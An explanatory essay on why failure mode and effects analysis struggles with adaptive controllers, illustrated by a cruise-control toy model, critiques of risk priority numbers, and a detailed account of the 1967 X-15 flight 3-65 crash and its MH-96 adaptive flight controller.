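# Listing the failure modes of adaptive controllers before deployment

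## Adaptive controllers, uncertain environments and the listing of failure modes

An adaptive controller is a control system that uses the data it receives to change its own settings while it runs. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes the field as a set of techniques for doing this when the dynamics of a process are unknown or change. The early work was for high-performance aircraft, which in the 1950s flew over such a wide range of conditions that an autopilot with constant settings suited only a small part of it (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*). Engineers have since used adaptive control on zinc-coating lines, a phosphate drying furnace and vibration dampers.

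Before a machine that can hurt people goes into service, its makers normally list the ways it can fail. One common method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), takes each part or function of a design and traces what happens if it fails. FMEA works best when the design does not change between the analysis and use. An adaptive controller keeps changing after the analysis, in ways that depend on surroundings the analysts can only partly describe.

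### The feedback loop

Cruise control in a lorry has all the parts of a feedback loop. A sensor measures the speed. The controller subtracts the measured speed from the speed the driver has set, multiplies the difference (the error) by a number called the gain, and moves the throttle by the result. The lorry speeds up or slows down, the sensor measures the new speed, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call the physical process under control the plant, which here is the lorry. The gain is one of the controller's parameters.

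The right gain depends on the plant. Suppose the loop makes one correction a second and each correction removes a fraction *r* of the error, where *r* is the gain multiplied by how strongly the lorry responds to the throttle. An error *e* then becomes (1 − *r*)*e* a second later. With *r* = 0.8, an error of 1 km/h shrinks to 0.2 and then to 0.04. The error shrinks toward zero for any *r* between 0 and 2.

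Now the driver unloads, and the lorry weighs a third as much. The same throttle movement produces three times the acceleration, so *r* rises to 2.4 and the multiplier becomes −1.4. A lorry that was 1 km/h too slow is 1.4 too fast a second later, then almost 2 too slow, then 2.7 too fast, even though nothing has broken. Real cruise controls are slower and gentler than this toy, but with them too, a gain that suits one plant can be unstable on another.

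### Four kinds of controller

A fixed controller never changes its gain. The lorry's designer would choose a gain low enough for the empty vehicle (*r* = 0.8 again) and accept that the controller removes only about a quarter of the error each second when the lorry is loaded. Engineers have spent decades developing tools to prove that such a loop is stable.

Gain scheduling replaces a single fixed gain with a table of gains. In an aircraft, the flight computer looks up the gains for the current airspeed, altitude and configuration. In the NASA paper *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) calls this partial adaptation and notes that the controller is fixed at any one flight condition, so engineers can test each set of gains at the condition for which they chose it. But they have to build the table beforehand, and Jacklin writes that a complete table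 for wing damage or a violent upset would need "infinite sets of conditions".

A frozen learned controller gets its parameters from training, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. The developers then fix the parameters and install the controller, so it adapts only during training. In service it always gives the same response to the same input, but nobody specified that response, and it may surprise the people who trained it.

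An in-service adaptive controller goes on changing while it works. A definition from 1957, which Annaswamy and Fradkov quote as the earliest in engineering, already has the essentials: the system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. A year later a group of engineers published a rule for doing so, since known as the MIT rule:

dθ/dt = −*k* · *e* · ∂*e*/∂θ

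Here θ is the parameter, *e* is the difference between the plant's output and the reference model's output, and *k* sets the speed of adjustment. The product *e* · ∂*e*/∂θ is the slope of half the squared error with respect to θ, so the rule always moves θ in the direction that reduces the error. This adjustment forms a second feedback loop around the first, and the outer loop can fail on its own. Engineers soon found that the MIT rule can become unstable, especially when the adjustment lags well behind the measurement of the error. Later designs start from a proof of stability, which relies on assumptions about the plant.

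Some designs adjust the controller directly, while others estimate a model of the plant as they run and recompute the controller from it. The difference matters less than one might expect when listing failures, because in both cases the number that determines whether the loop is stable is set only after the analysis.

### Nonlinear, non-deterministic, or both

People often describe adaptive control as unpredictable, and the word covers three separate things.

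A plant is nonlinear when its response is not proportional to its input. For example, a wing's lift increases as the wing tilts further into the airflow, until at some angle the flow separates from the wing and the lift drops. Tests at 5 and 10 degrees do not show what happens at 20, even though the wing may still respond the same way every time it is tested at a given angle.

For the engineer's purposes, an environment is non-deterministic when nobody can specify its inputs in advance. Examples of such inputs are gusts and the behaviour of other traffic.

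A program is non-deterministic when the same inputs from the same starting state can produce different outputs, for instance because it draws random numbers or because two processors finish in a different order. Most adaptive control code is deterministic. In *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a set of slides for an aerospace control committee, Jacklin (2006) titles one slide "Most Controllers Are Deterministic" and attributes the uncertainty to the learning environment. He thinks it reasonable to require that an adaptive controller behave predictably when it starts from the same conditions and receives the same history of inputs. A practical worry is that a controller may have to restart in flight, where the starting conditions are no longer those of the test.

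An engineer can replay a recorded flight through the controller's code and get exactly the same gains, but she can't know what data the controller will learn from on future flights. This is a narrower problem than the software being unpredictable. Because the uncertainty is in the data, even a perfect review of the code would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### How an FMEA works

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a white paper from the quality centre of Germany's car industry association, divides the analysis into seven steps: planning, structure, function, failure, risk, optimization and documentation. The middle steps produce a worksheet with one row per failure mode.

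The analysts first break the system into items, which may be subsystems, single components or pieces of software, and write down the function of each. Then they postulate each item's failure modes. SAE's *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), an aerospace guide, defines failure as the "inability of an item to perform its required function within previously specified limits". The failure mode is how the item fails, and the cause is why. For many common components, the analysts can use standard lists of failure modes.

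Next, the analysts trace the effects of each failure on the item itself, then one level up, then on the whole system. In the functional form of the analysis, they fail each function "one at a time", and they repeat the tracing for every operating mode in which the effects differ. For example, a landing gear fault is harmless in cruise but may cause serious harm on landing.

The next step is to score each failure, usually from 1 to 10. Severity rates the worst potential consequence, occurrence rates how likely the failure is, and detection rates how hard it is to notice, with 10 for a failure that almost always goes unnoticed. The last step is to choose an action, which can be a design change, a backup or a warning.

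For example, the function of one aircraft sensor is to report to the controller how fast the nose is rising or falling. One failure mode is that the sensor sticks and keeps reporting its last value. The cause might be a fault in its electronics. The controller then lacks the true rate it needs to damp the motion, so the nose begins to swing and the pilot may lose control of the aircraft. Illustrative scores are 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence (such sensors rarely stick) and 3 for detection (a signal that never changes is easy to spot). Practitioners call the product of these scores, here 54, the risk priority number. The action is to fit a second sensor and compare the two readings.

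The multiplication has a well-known flaw, which is that the scores are ranks and ranks do not support multiplication. An 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) sets out the consequences, drawing on earlier work by an engineer named Bowles. Only 120 different products can occur between 1 and 1,000, and 24 combinations of scores give 60. Raising the severity, which is the first score, by one point adds 64 to the product of 3 × 8 × 8 but only 24 to that of 8 × 3 × 8, although both products start at 192. Quality Digest (2020) gives an example of two failures with the same product, 240: one scored 10 × 8 × 3 that can kill the customer, and one scored 3 × 8 × 10 that is a minor annoyance inspectors seldom catch.

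Car makers have since dropped the product. The handbook that the American and German industry bodies issued together in 2019 replaces it with Action Priority tables, as AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* sets out. The analyst looks up the combination of scores, and severity weighs most, then occurrence, then detection. SAE's *J1739* (2021), the car industry's own FMEA standard, introduced the method too. Elsewhere the old number survives. The team behind *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* multiplied the three scores and took products of 100 or more for further study. On that threshold the stuck rate sensor, at 54, would have dropped out of view with a severity of 9. (The older car-industry practice had a patch for such cases: a severity of 9 or 10 demanded attention whatever the product.)

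Better tables repair the ranking of rows. They do nothing for a failure that has no row.

### A row for a gain that has adapted too far

Suppose the analysts of the same aircraft try to enter a problem like the lorry's in their worksheet. The adaptive gain in the pitch loop has risen too high, but no part has broken.

| Column | Rate sensor sticks | Adapted gain too high, no part broken |
|---|---|---|
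| Function | Report the pitch rate | Scale the command to the error |
| Failure mode | Output holds its last value | Gain above what the aircraft tolerates at that moment; no fixed figure |
| Cause | Electronic fault | No defect; the rule followed its data |
| Effect | Loss of damping, possible loss of control | Anything from a tremor to loss of control |
| Severity | 9 | 9 or 10, taking the worst case |
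| Occurrence | 2 | Cannot be filled |
| Detection | 3 | Cannot be filled |
| Product | 54 | None |
| Action | Second sensor, with comparison | A limit on the gain, at a value nobody can yet state |

The first difficulty is defining a failure mode. SAE defines failure in terms of "previously specified limits", but a limit on the gain is hard to specify in advance because a gain that is too high for the empty lorry is right for the loaded one. For a fixed controller, engineers state the distance to instability as a gain margin. In the lorry loop with *r* = 0.8, the gain could rise by a factor of 2.5 before the error stopped shrinking. Jacklin objects that such margins lose their meaning when the controller changes its own gains during operation, though a simulation can still compute them at a given moment by holding the gains fixed.

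There is no failure rate on which to base the occurrence rating for a failure of adaptation. A maintenance department can count how often sensors stick, but nobody keeps statistics on the sequences of speeds, loads and gusts that make a gain climb too high.

Detection also fails, because every component works and so passes its self-test. A monitor cannot simply compare the learned parameters with the correct ones, either. Jacklin notes that for a single artificial neuron that sums six weighted inputs into one output, the weights that give the right answer may not be unique and may not exist. The pilot may feel the nose begin to swing, but only once the failure is already affecting the aircraft.

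The obvious action is to cap the gain, and designers do this. But a cap low enough to be safe in every condition leads back to the fixed controller and gives up the benefit of adapting. Setting a higher cap requires knowing the limit that is missing from the failure-mode cell.

The worksheet does have a place for this, but the entry would be too broad to lead to any test or design change. SAE's guide covers software as well as hardware, and it lists the usual functional failure modes as a function not being performed or being performed incorrectly. "Gain adaptation performs incorrectly" is therefore a legitimate row, although it is strictly false, since the adaptation did what its designer specified. According to the same guide, a software analysis assumes that the design documents accurately represent what the developers will build. An adaptive controller's design documents do represent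 its code, but they do not contain the gain.

Jacklin is less pessimistic about listing all software failure modes. In his review of the tasks in the standard for airborne software, he marks this one as no more difficult for adaptive systems, apart from the added complexity. This is fair for crashes, overflows and wrong outputs. Later in the paper, however, he asks for verification plans that cover "all failure modes of the learning algorithms", a demand that the gain row does not meet. He also finds it very hard to specify any test that would show that learning reaches the correct values under all conditions. Engineers have tried to extend the method, and NASA's F-15 flights with a neural network produced an FMEA adapted to such networks.

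The row describes a hazard more than a failure mode. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, whether or not any component has failed, such as the nose swinging in a growing oscillation or the lorry surging on a crowded road. A stuck sensor can cause such a state, and so can a gain that was right ten minutes earlier. An analysis that starts from components finds only the causes that begin with a broken component.

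### Four sources of difficulty

#### Too many combinations

A straightforward way to look for dangerous conditions is to choose a few test values for each parameter and simulate every combination. Three parameters at five values each require 5³ = 125 runs. A realistic study has more parameters, such as airspeed, altitude, weight, centre of gravity, several sensor errors and the controller's starting gains. Twelve parameters at five values each require 5¹² = 244,140,625 runs. At one second per run, one computer would take nearly eight years. A thousand computers would take about three days, but adding four more parameters would multiply the work by 625.

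Even the finished grid tests only its own points, and a nonlinear plant may fail between them. Engineers therefore seldom run full grids. They sample, or they steer the search towards regions where stability is getting worse. Both methods help to find failures but don't show that the remaining space is free of them. Jacklin considers sparse grids unacceptable for certification if they leave large regions unexplored.

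FMEA avoids a combinatorial explosion by considering one failure at a time. A system with 200 failure modes needs only 200 rows, while covering combinations would add 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. However, a danger that needs two conditions at once, such as a heavy load and a slightly slow actuator, doesn't appear in the row for either condition.

#### Failures by interaction

Accidents can happen without any component failing. Harper wrote *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* around October 2000, after an argument on a mailing list about how to assure a system that changes itself. The paper cites a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Its wheel brakes and spoilers (panels on the wing that act as an airbrake) were designed to activate only once the aircraft's weight rested evenly on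 its wheels. The crew had received wrong information about the wind and came in too fast, with the aircraft banked. The wings kept producing lift, so the weight did not settle, and neither system came on for a considerable part of the runway.

Harper thinks the braking logic was correct, because braking hard on unevenly loaded wheels can throw an aircraft off the side of the runway. His account rests on internet material and his memory of press reports. One could equally call the waiting condition a flaw in the requirements. Either way, an analyst who checked each component would have found that the weight sensors measured the weight and the brakes responded to the sensors. Harper concludes that a system can take a reasonable action and still end in an unsafe state if the outside disturbance is large enough. Cases like this led to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding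 control actions that are unsafe in some context.

The A320's braking logic did not adapt. With an adaptive controller, the same kind of interaction is more complicated because the disturbance also influences the gains the controller sets. A gust that pushes the aircraft about for ten seconds leaves those gains changed after it has passed.

#### Parameters that depend on history

Suppose the lorry now has an adaptive cruise control that has tuned itself to a full load over a long day. When the driver unloads and pulls away, the gain is three times what the empty vehicle needs. Whether this matters depends on whether the adaptation rule lowers the gain before the oscillation grows too large. The classical stability proofs don't settle this because, as Jacklin points out, they show that the system eventually returns to a neighbourhood of the undisturbed state but don't guarantee how fast. The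 designer can't simply speed up the adaptation, since fast adaptation in the presence of noise tends to produce its own oscillations. In practice, engineers choose the adaptation speed by trial and error in simulation.

Quiet periods are a problem too. On a long flat road at constant speed the throttle hardly moves, so the data hold almost no information about how the lorry responds. A learning rule that keeps running fits its parameters to sensor noise, and in Jacklin's account the learning can then diverge. The remedies are to switch learning off when the error is small, or to add a small disturbance that keeps the data informative, though this makes the ride rougher. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the dilemma to Feldbaum, a control theorist who argued in 1960 that a controller of an uncertain system must both probe and be cautious, and that too much of either interferes with the other.

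Two identical controllers in identical vehicles can therefore have different gains at the same corner because the vehicles took different roads to reach it. An analyst who wants to list the controller's possible states has to list the possible driving histories.

Small differences in a history can also matter. If two flights begin 0.001 degrees apart in pitch but are otherwise alike, and that difference, too small for the instruments to detect, doubles every second, it reaches about 1 degree after ten seconds and nearly 33 degrees after fifteen. Measuring the starting state ten times more finely postpones the same divergence by only 3.3 seconds, so better instruments help little. A well-damped loop, however, shrinks such differences, which is why most flights are uneventful. The doubling happens in the unstable regions, which the analysis is supposed to find.

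#### Environments that nobody has fully described

Every method so far, including the grid and the worksheet, needs a description of the environment as input. Adaptive controllers tend to be used where this description is weakest, because their designers want them to cope with damage and unexpected operating conditions. Jacklin acknowledges this limit in his 2006 slides, writing that testing "totally relies on the engineer to identify all test scenarios".

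Shebl and colleagues provide a rare measurement, from hospitals, of how well people list failure modes in advance. Two teams of health professionals carried out FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and the researchers compared the results with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small, and incident reports are an incomplete record of what goes wrong. Even so, the teams missed a failure as basic as a patient not getting the drug, in a familiar process with nothing adaptive in it.

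## The X-15's self-adjusting flight controller and the 1967 crash

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968 to study flight at extreme speed and altitude. The third of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which Minneapolis-Honeywell had developed for a planned spaceplane, the X-20 Dyna-Soar. The MH-96 flew 65 times. On the last of those flights, on 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up in the air and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

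### A gain held at the edge of oscillation

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet (14 km) and released it. The rocket engine burned for some 80 seconds, and the aircraft coasted up to as much as 354,200 feet (108 km) before falling back into the atmosphere and gliding to a landing. The whole flight took about 12 minutes. Over the programme, the dynamic pressure (the push of the oncoming air) ranged from 1,889 pounds per square foot to almost nothing. A tail surface that turns the aircraft sharply in dense air has almost no air to push against near the top of the climb, so the controller's ideal gain changes greatly within one flight.

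The MH-96 adjusted its gain in flight to find the right value. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pilot's stick kept its mechanical link to the tail and also sent an electrical signal to a small circuit called the model. The model converted this signal into the rotation rate the designers wanted from the aircraft, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between the wanted and measured rates by the gain, and moved the tail by that amount.

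A high gain makes the aircraft follow the model even when the aircraft's properties change. As a simplification, suppose that the rate of rotation settles at *L* · *K* times the difference between the wanted and actual rates, where *K* is the gain and *L* is the effectiveness of the tail. The aircraft reaches a fraction *LK*/(1 + *LK*) of the wanted rate. Halving the tail's effectiveness lowers this fraction from 95% to 91% if *LK* starts at 20, but from 67% to 50% if it starts at 2.

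Too high a gain makes the loop oscillate, like the cruise control in the empty lorry. The MH-96 located this limit by going up to it. A part called the gain changer raised the gain until the loop began a small limit cycle, which is an oscillation that keeps itself going at a steady size, and then held the oscillation below a set level. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), describe the steps. A filter passed only signals near the natural frequency of the loop that moved the tail, a rectifier turned them into a voltage proportional to their size, and a circuit compared this voltage with a fixed reference. The difference drove the motors that changed the gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), write the input to the gain computer as

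*y* = |*G* · δ| − *k*

where δ is the controller's command to the tail, *G* is the filter and *k* is the largest acceptable oscillation. When *y* is positive the gain falls, and when it is negative the gain rises.

This was an ingenious way to deal with the empty cell in the worksheet. The controller measured which gain the aircraft would tolerate at each speed and height, so nobody had to know it in advance. The designers didn't need a table of gains or an airspeed sensor for looking up values in it.

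The MH-96 also used its gain as a sign of how thin the air was. In very thin air, the X-15 turned by firing small rockets called reaction controls. The MH-96 armed these rockets when the average gain rose to 90% of the maximum and disarmed them when it fell to 60%, to save fuel.

### What the engineers found before flight

The engineers had studied the design on analogue computers and flown a similar system on an F-101 fighter. New problems appeared as soon as they connected the hardware to a ground simulator, which had a full-size copy of the X-15's controls, including the cables and linkages, and a computer that calculated the aircraft's motion.

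The X-15's linkages had far more lost motion, or hysteresis, than the F-101's, so small commands from the controller could fail to move the tail. The gain rose to its maximum at high altitude and became too high as the aircraft descended into thicker air. But the slack in the linkages kept the loop open, so no oscillation appeared and the gain stayed at its maximum. A disturbance large enough to take up the slack then closed the loop with the gain well above its limit. The servos, which carried out the controller's commands, moved faster than the hydraulic actuators could follow, and this shook the pilot's stick. The engineers fitted flow restrictors that slowed the servos to about the actuators' top speed of 26 degrees a second. They also changed the gain computer to reduce an excessive gain before the pilot could notice the shaking. The shaking stopped, but the gain was still slow to come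 down during entry on later flights.

Sharp stick movements caused the opposite problem by lowering the gain. In thin air, the gain could fall far enough to disarm the reaction controls until it recovered. The engineers added a filter to keep slow, large pilot inputs out of the gain computer and changed the arming logic to tolerate brief dips in gain.

Structural resonance took longer to deal with. On an earlier flight, the much weaker fixed-gain system had made the horizontal tail vibrate at its natural frequency, and the MH-96's higher gains would have made the vibration worse. The engineers designed a notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies. But a deep notch also delays signals outside the band, and the delay caused unwanted limit cycles, so they settled for a less severe filter and lowered the whole range of permitted gains.

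Even after the changes, the servos could still command the tail to move faster than its actuators could move it, a problem that never went away. In the simulator, the aircraft followed a small roll command closely, but a large one hit the actuators' speed limit, so the aircraft's response fell well short of the model's and it slipped sideways. NASA notes that in some conditions the pilot could have lost control this way, particularly if a large pitch command caused the actuators to hit their limit. The engineers therefore knew the outline of the mechanism that later destroyed the aircraft.

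### Reliable parts

The MH-96 was dependable, judged by its components. It had duplicate damper channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other supplied the missing gain. Parallel fixed-gain channels provided a minimum gain. In 65 flights, NASA counted two persistent failures that affected performance, only one of which the pilot noticed. Technicians found eight more failed electronic components during maintenance. Reliability models predicted a mean time between failures of 200 hours for the whole MH-96, compared with 100 hours for the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft. For the MH-96's electronics alone, they predicted 100,000 hours. The servos, which had no duplicates, accounted for most of the difference between the electronics and the whole system.

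The 200-hour figure looks optimistic. At 12 minutes each, 65 flights total 13 hours. A system that fails once in 200 hours should fail about once in a thousand such flights, but this one failed twice in 65. However, two failures are a small sample, and the equipment also ran on the ground and under the bomber's wing, so its total operating time was longer than 13 hours.

The figures count parts that stop working. The same report also lists flight at gains above the critical value among the system's disadvantages, because it "resulted in divergent airplane motions", which can happen without any part breaking. The 65 flights include the fatal one.

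Thompson and Welsh write that the gain usually differed from the critical value required by theory, but that only extreme cases mattered to the pilot. Pilots gave the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft similar ratings in normal flight. At high altitude and on entry, where the MH-96 damped out oscillations before the air became dense, one X-15 pilot called it "vastly superior". Thompson and Welsh, however, saw no substantial improvement in handling overall. They also write that because the controller compensated for everything, the stick felt the same and the nose did not drop as the aircraft slowed down, so the aircraft felt solid to the pilot until the moment he lost control.

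A controller that compensates for a weak component also hides the weakness from the person who might have reported it, so it affects the detection score in an FMEA.

### How saturation hid the oscillation

Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and stick movements all contain some energy at the frequency the filter passed. The MH-96 could not distinguish this energy from the oscillation it was meant to detect, so it lowered the gain. This happened often and usually did little harm.

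A gain that was too high was more dangerous, and it came from saturation, which occurs when a component reaches its output limit. Suppose a circuit can put out at most 10 units and receives a large, slow command of 15 units. An oscillation of 1 unit on top of the command makes the input swing between 14 and 16, but the output stays at 10. Because the oscillation is missing from the output, the filter passes nothing, and the gain changer raises the gain of a loop that is already unstable.

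The oscillation then grows until it reaches the actuators' speed limit. To follow a sine wave of amplitude *A* at frequency *f*, a control surface needs a top speed of 2π*fA*. At 26 degrees a second and one cycle a second, the X-15's tail could follow about 4 degrees either side of centre. Beyond that, rate limiting sets in, and the surface runs back and forth at constant speed, tracing a sawtooth and falling behind the command. A damping movement that arrives late enough pushes the aircraft in the direction it is already swinging. At the speed limit the oscillation stops growing but sustains itself as a large limit cycle, instead of the small one the designers intended.

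The X-15 was especially vulnerable because it had no separate surfaces for roll. Its two horizontal tail panels moved together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to roll it. If a pitch demand was already driving both panels at full speed, a roll demand could not make either move faster, and the aircraft lost both roll control and roll damping.

NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason. It prints the record of one, in which the pilot had made only a modest pitch command with some roll. Because the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above critical, even a small input could saturate the electronics, and the pitch and roll rates went off the recorder's scale. The crash was the system's last flight, so at least one of these incidents came before it.

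The engineers had made things worse by adding the MH-96 to the existing mechanical controls. This let the pilot move the tail farther than the electronics could command, which could saturate the electronics. Thompson and Welsh suggest a purely electrical stick as the obvious remedy, though not always a practical one.

### Flight 3-65

The aircraft crashed on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the clock times, and Thompson and Welsh describe how the gains behaved.

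At 10:30:07 the B-52 released the X-15 for a planned climb to 250,000 feet. The X-15 carried several experiments, including a probe in the right wingtip pod. The probe, which a commercial electric motor moved back and forth, had flown at lower altitudes without trouble. According to a NASA article on the later review of the accident, the motor contained a high-voltage component, which the designers did not know because they had no specifications for it.

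At 10:31:07, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc in the thin air. For the next two and three-quarter minutes, the arcing put noise into the aircraft's electrical system, and the noise repeatedly pushed the MH-96's gains down and slowed their recovery. This would have mattered little in dense air, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But on the way to 250,000 feet, low gain kept the automatic reaction controls off for nearly the whole coast. No light indicated this to the pilot. By bad luck, each time he was due to carry out a particular manoeuvre, the reaction controls had just rearmed, and the aircraft responded.

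At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the inertial computer and the instruments. Six seconds later, with the lights still on, he switched his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 he rocked the wings for an experiment and exceeded the specified bank angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he told the ground that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, which the noise had disengaged, but he had them back within about five seconds. At 10:32:51 the ground controller told him that he was going over the peak of his climb at about 261,000 feet.

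At 10:33:05 Adams changed to the left-hand stick, which fired the reaction rockets directly. He apparently read the display as if it were in its normal mode, and his corrections turned the nose further from the flight path. The automatic reaction controls would have resisted the turn if they had been working. Twenty seconds later the flight controller on the ground told him that he was a little high but in "real good shape". The control room seems to have had no direct view of the aircraft's heading, because the accident board later recommended installing a heading indicator there, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*.

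At 10:33:39 Adams said that the controls felt "squirrelly". The electrical noise stopped at 10:33:53. By then the aircraft was turning sideways to its flight path, and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin. Thompson and Welsh place the start of the spin at 240,000 feet, while *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that the aircraft entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

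About ten seconds into the spin, the yaw damper cut out. A circuit designed to detect a failed gyroscope disconnected the yaw gyroscope whenever the yaw rate went above 20 degrees a second. In this case the gyroscope was working, and the aircraft was turning that fast. Meanwhile, the pilot's large commands and the violent motion masked the signals that would normally have lowered the gains, so all the gains rose to their maximum.

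After three turns, at 10:34:30, the aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down in a 45-degree dive. The dive might have been survivable with working controls. But the air was thickening quickly, the pitch gain was still at its maximum, and at 10:34:37 the pitch loop went unstable. The tail panels swept through 20 degrees at 26 degrees a second, and Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. He did not reduce the gain by hand. Thompson and Welsh suggest this may have been because nothing indicated a fault in the system, or because he was enduring violent motion and heavy acceleration.

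At 10:34:54, four minutes and 47 seconds after launch, the aircraft began to break up. Thompson and Welsh give the height as about 60,000 feet. A NASA history has it nearing 65,000 feet, with more than 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways. (The same history puts the break-up 10 minutes and 35 seconds after launch, which looks like a clock time mistaken for a duration.)

### Two explanations

In all the accounts, the controller entered a limit cycle after the spin and the pilot could not recover from it. The accounts differ on what led to this.

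Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, using wind tunnel results, flight measurements and theory for the aerodynamics. On a normal mission the simulated aircraft generally kept within 1% of the maximum altitude and 3% of the maximum speed. They then represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness on the right tail panel, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The heading drifted to around 15 degrees and hovered there, much as in the accident. Near its peak altitude the aircraft left its planned path and went into a spinning dive, and the adaptive gain showed limit-cycle behaviour. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. They attribute the missing recovery to their simulated controls, which did not include the pilot's spin technique.

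On this view, the fault changed the aircraft so much that no gain available to the MH-96 could compensate. Dydek and colleagues designed a modern adaptive controller with a proof of stability and claim that it would have kept all of the nearly 200 flights safe.

The simulation shows that such a loss of effectiveness could have caused something like the accident, and the paper describes its findings as "sufficient conditions". Several details count against this being what happened. The paper relies on the radio transcript and states that no recorded flight data were available, but Thompson and Welsh had published a plot of the flight's altitude, attitude, servo movement and pitch gain in 1970. The model's four control inputs are the engine, the two tail panels and the rudder. It leaves out the reaction controls, and the aircraft's lack of them at the top of the climb is central to Thompson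 and Welsh's explanation. The paper also doesn't mention the loss of effectiveness ending, whereas the real noise stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin and 44 seconds before the limit cycle began.

The claim for the modern controller needs the same caution. Its design equations include a loss of control effectiveness and a limit on how far the surfaces can move, so it was built for the kind of fault that the simulation supplies. The final oscillation in the real flight, however, ran into a limit on how *fast* the surfaces could move. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) are more careful in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, where they write of how events "might have led" to the crash and name the new controller after its handling of magnitude saturation. The account has been influential, and their paper won the IEEE Control Systems Society's award for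 the outstanding paper in its magazine.

The other explanation starts from the flight data. Orr and colleagues combined reconstructed data with a simulation of the MH-96 and traced the accident to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that both disturbed the aircraft and misled the pilot. Barshi and colleagues go furthest in shifting blame from the controller. They say the latent cause was the failure to test the experimental equipment in flight conditions, and the proximate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot. They find no evidence of spatial disorientation, which the accident board had suspected, during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by abandoning the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

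However, they list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain among the contributing factors, and they attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the oscillations the controller induced. They also believe Adams would probably have avoided the oscillations if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took up the left-hand stick, as procedure required.

In the NASA article, Orr adds that each anomaly, including the limit cycle, had seemed harmless within its own subsystem. His team studied the oscillation with describing functions, a pencil-and-paper method that predates cheap computers and replaces a nonlinear component with its effective gain for a sine wave of a given size. A component that clips passes a smaller share of a larger wave. If a loop's gain is three times the critical value, an oscillation grows until the component passes only a third of it, which happens when the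 wave reaching the component peaks at about 3.8 times the clipping level. Rate limiting needs a fuller calculation because it also adds delay. Engineers can use the method to predict the conditions under which an oscillation will sustain itself, but they will see it in a simulation only if they run the right case. Orr thinks that designers relying on simulation alone might have missed this oscillation.

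The flight data fit the second explanation better, at least for the route into the spin. Whether the adaptive element misbehaved depends partly on what "misbehaved" means. The gain was too low to arm the rockets during the coast and too high for the tail in the dive, but both times the gain changer responded to its input signal as its circuit dictated. Thompson and Welsh write that the system "functioned as designed" but that the design had not accounted for this combination of conditions and pilot response. They do not excuse the adaptive feature, because it was meant to work despite such real-world complications.

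### What an FMEA could have listed

The planners had listed possible failures for this flight. *X-15 Flight Request*, which E. J. Adkins of the X-15 Research Projects Office approved when the flight was scheduled for 31 October 1967, gives responses to seven malfunctions after launch. If a damper failed after engine shutdown, the pilot was to make a gentler entry, at an angle of attack of 15 degrees instead of 20. After an inertial failure, he was to proceed as planned and switch the display to angle of attack and sideslip. Adams proceeded, but he switched the display to its precision mode, which the plan scheduled for engine shutdown. If the warning lights counted as an inertial failure, the listed response might have prevented the misreading.

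Each entry covers one malfunction, as in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). But on the day of the 1967 crash, a single arcing motor disturbed the gains, the dampers and the instruments together.

| Step in the accident | Who relies on it | What an FMEA could have done |
|---|---|---|
| One tail panel loses 80% of its effect | Dydek and colleagues | Listed it as a partial loss of function; tracing the effect would take a simulation |
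| Probe motor arcs at altitude | Barshi and colleagues | Listed it, if the analysis had covered equipment that was not flight-critical |
| Low gain disarms the reaction controls | Thompson and Welsh | Listed it; engineers had already seen sharp stick inputs do the same |
| Detector disconnects a working gyroscope | Thompson and Welsh | Listed it as a false alarm, though few would have thought of a spin as the cause |
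| Pilot misreads the display | Barshi and colleagues | Missed it, unless the analysis treated the pilot's tasks as items |
| Gain far above critical with no part broken | Both explanations, for the final dive | Described the effect, but with no failed item, no failure rate and no fixed limit |

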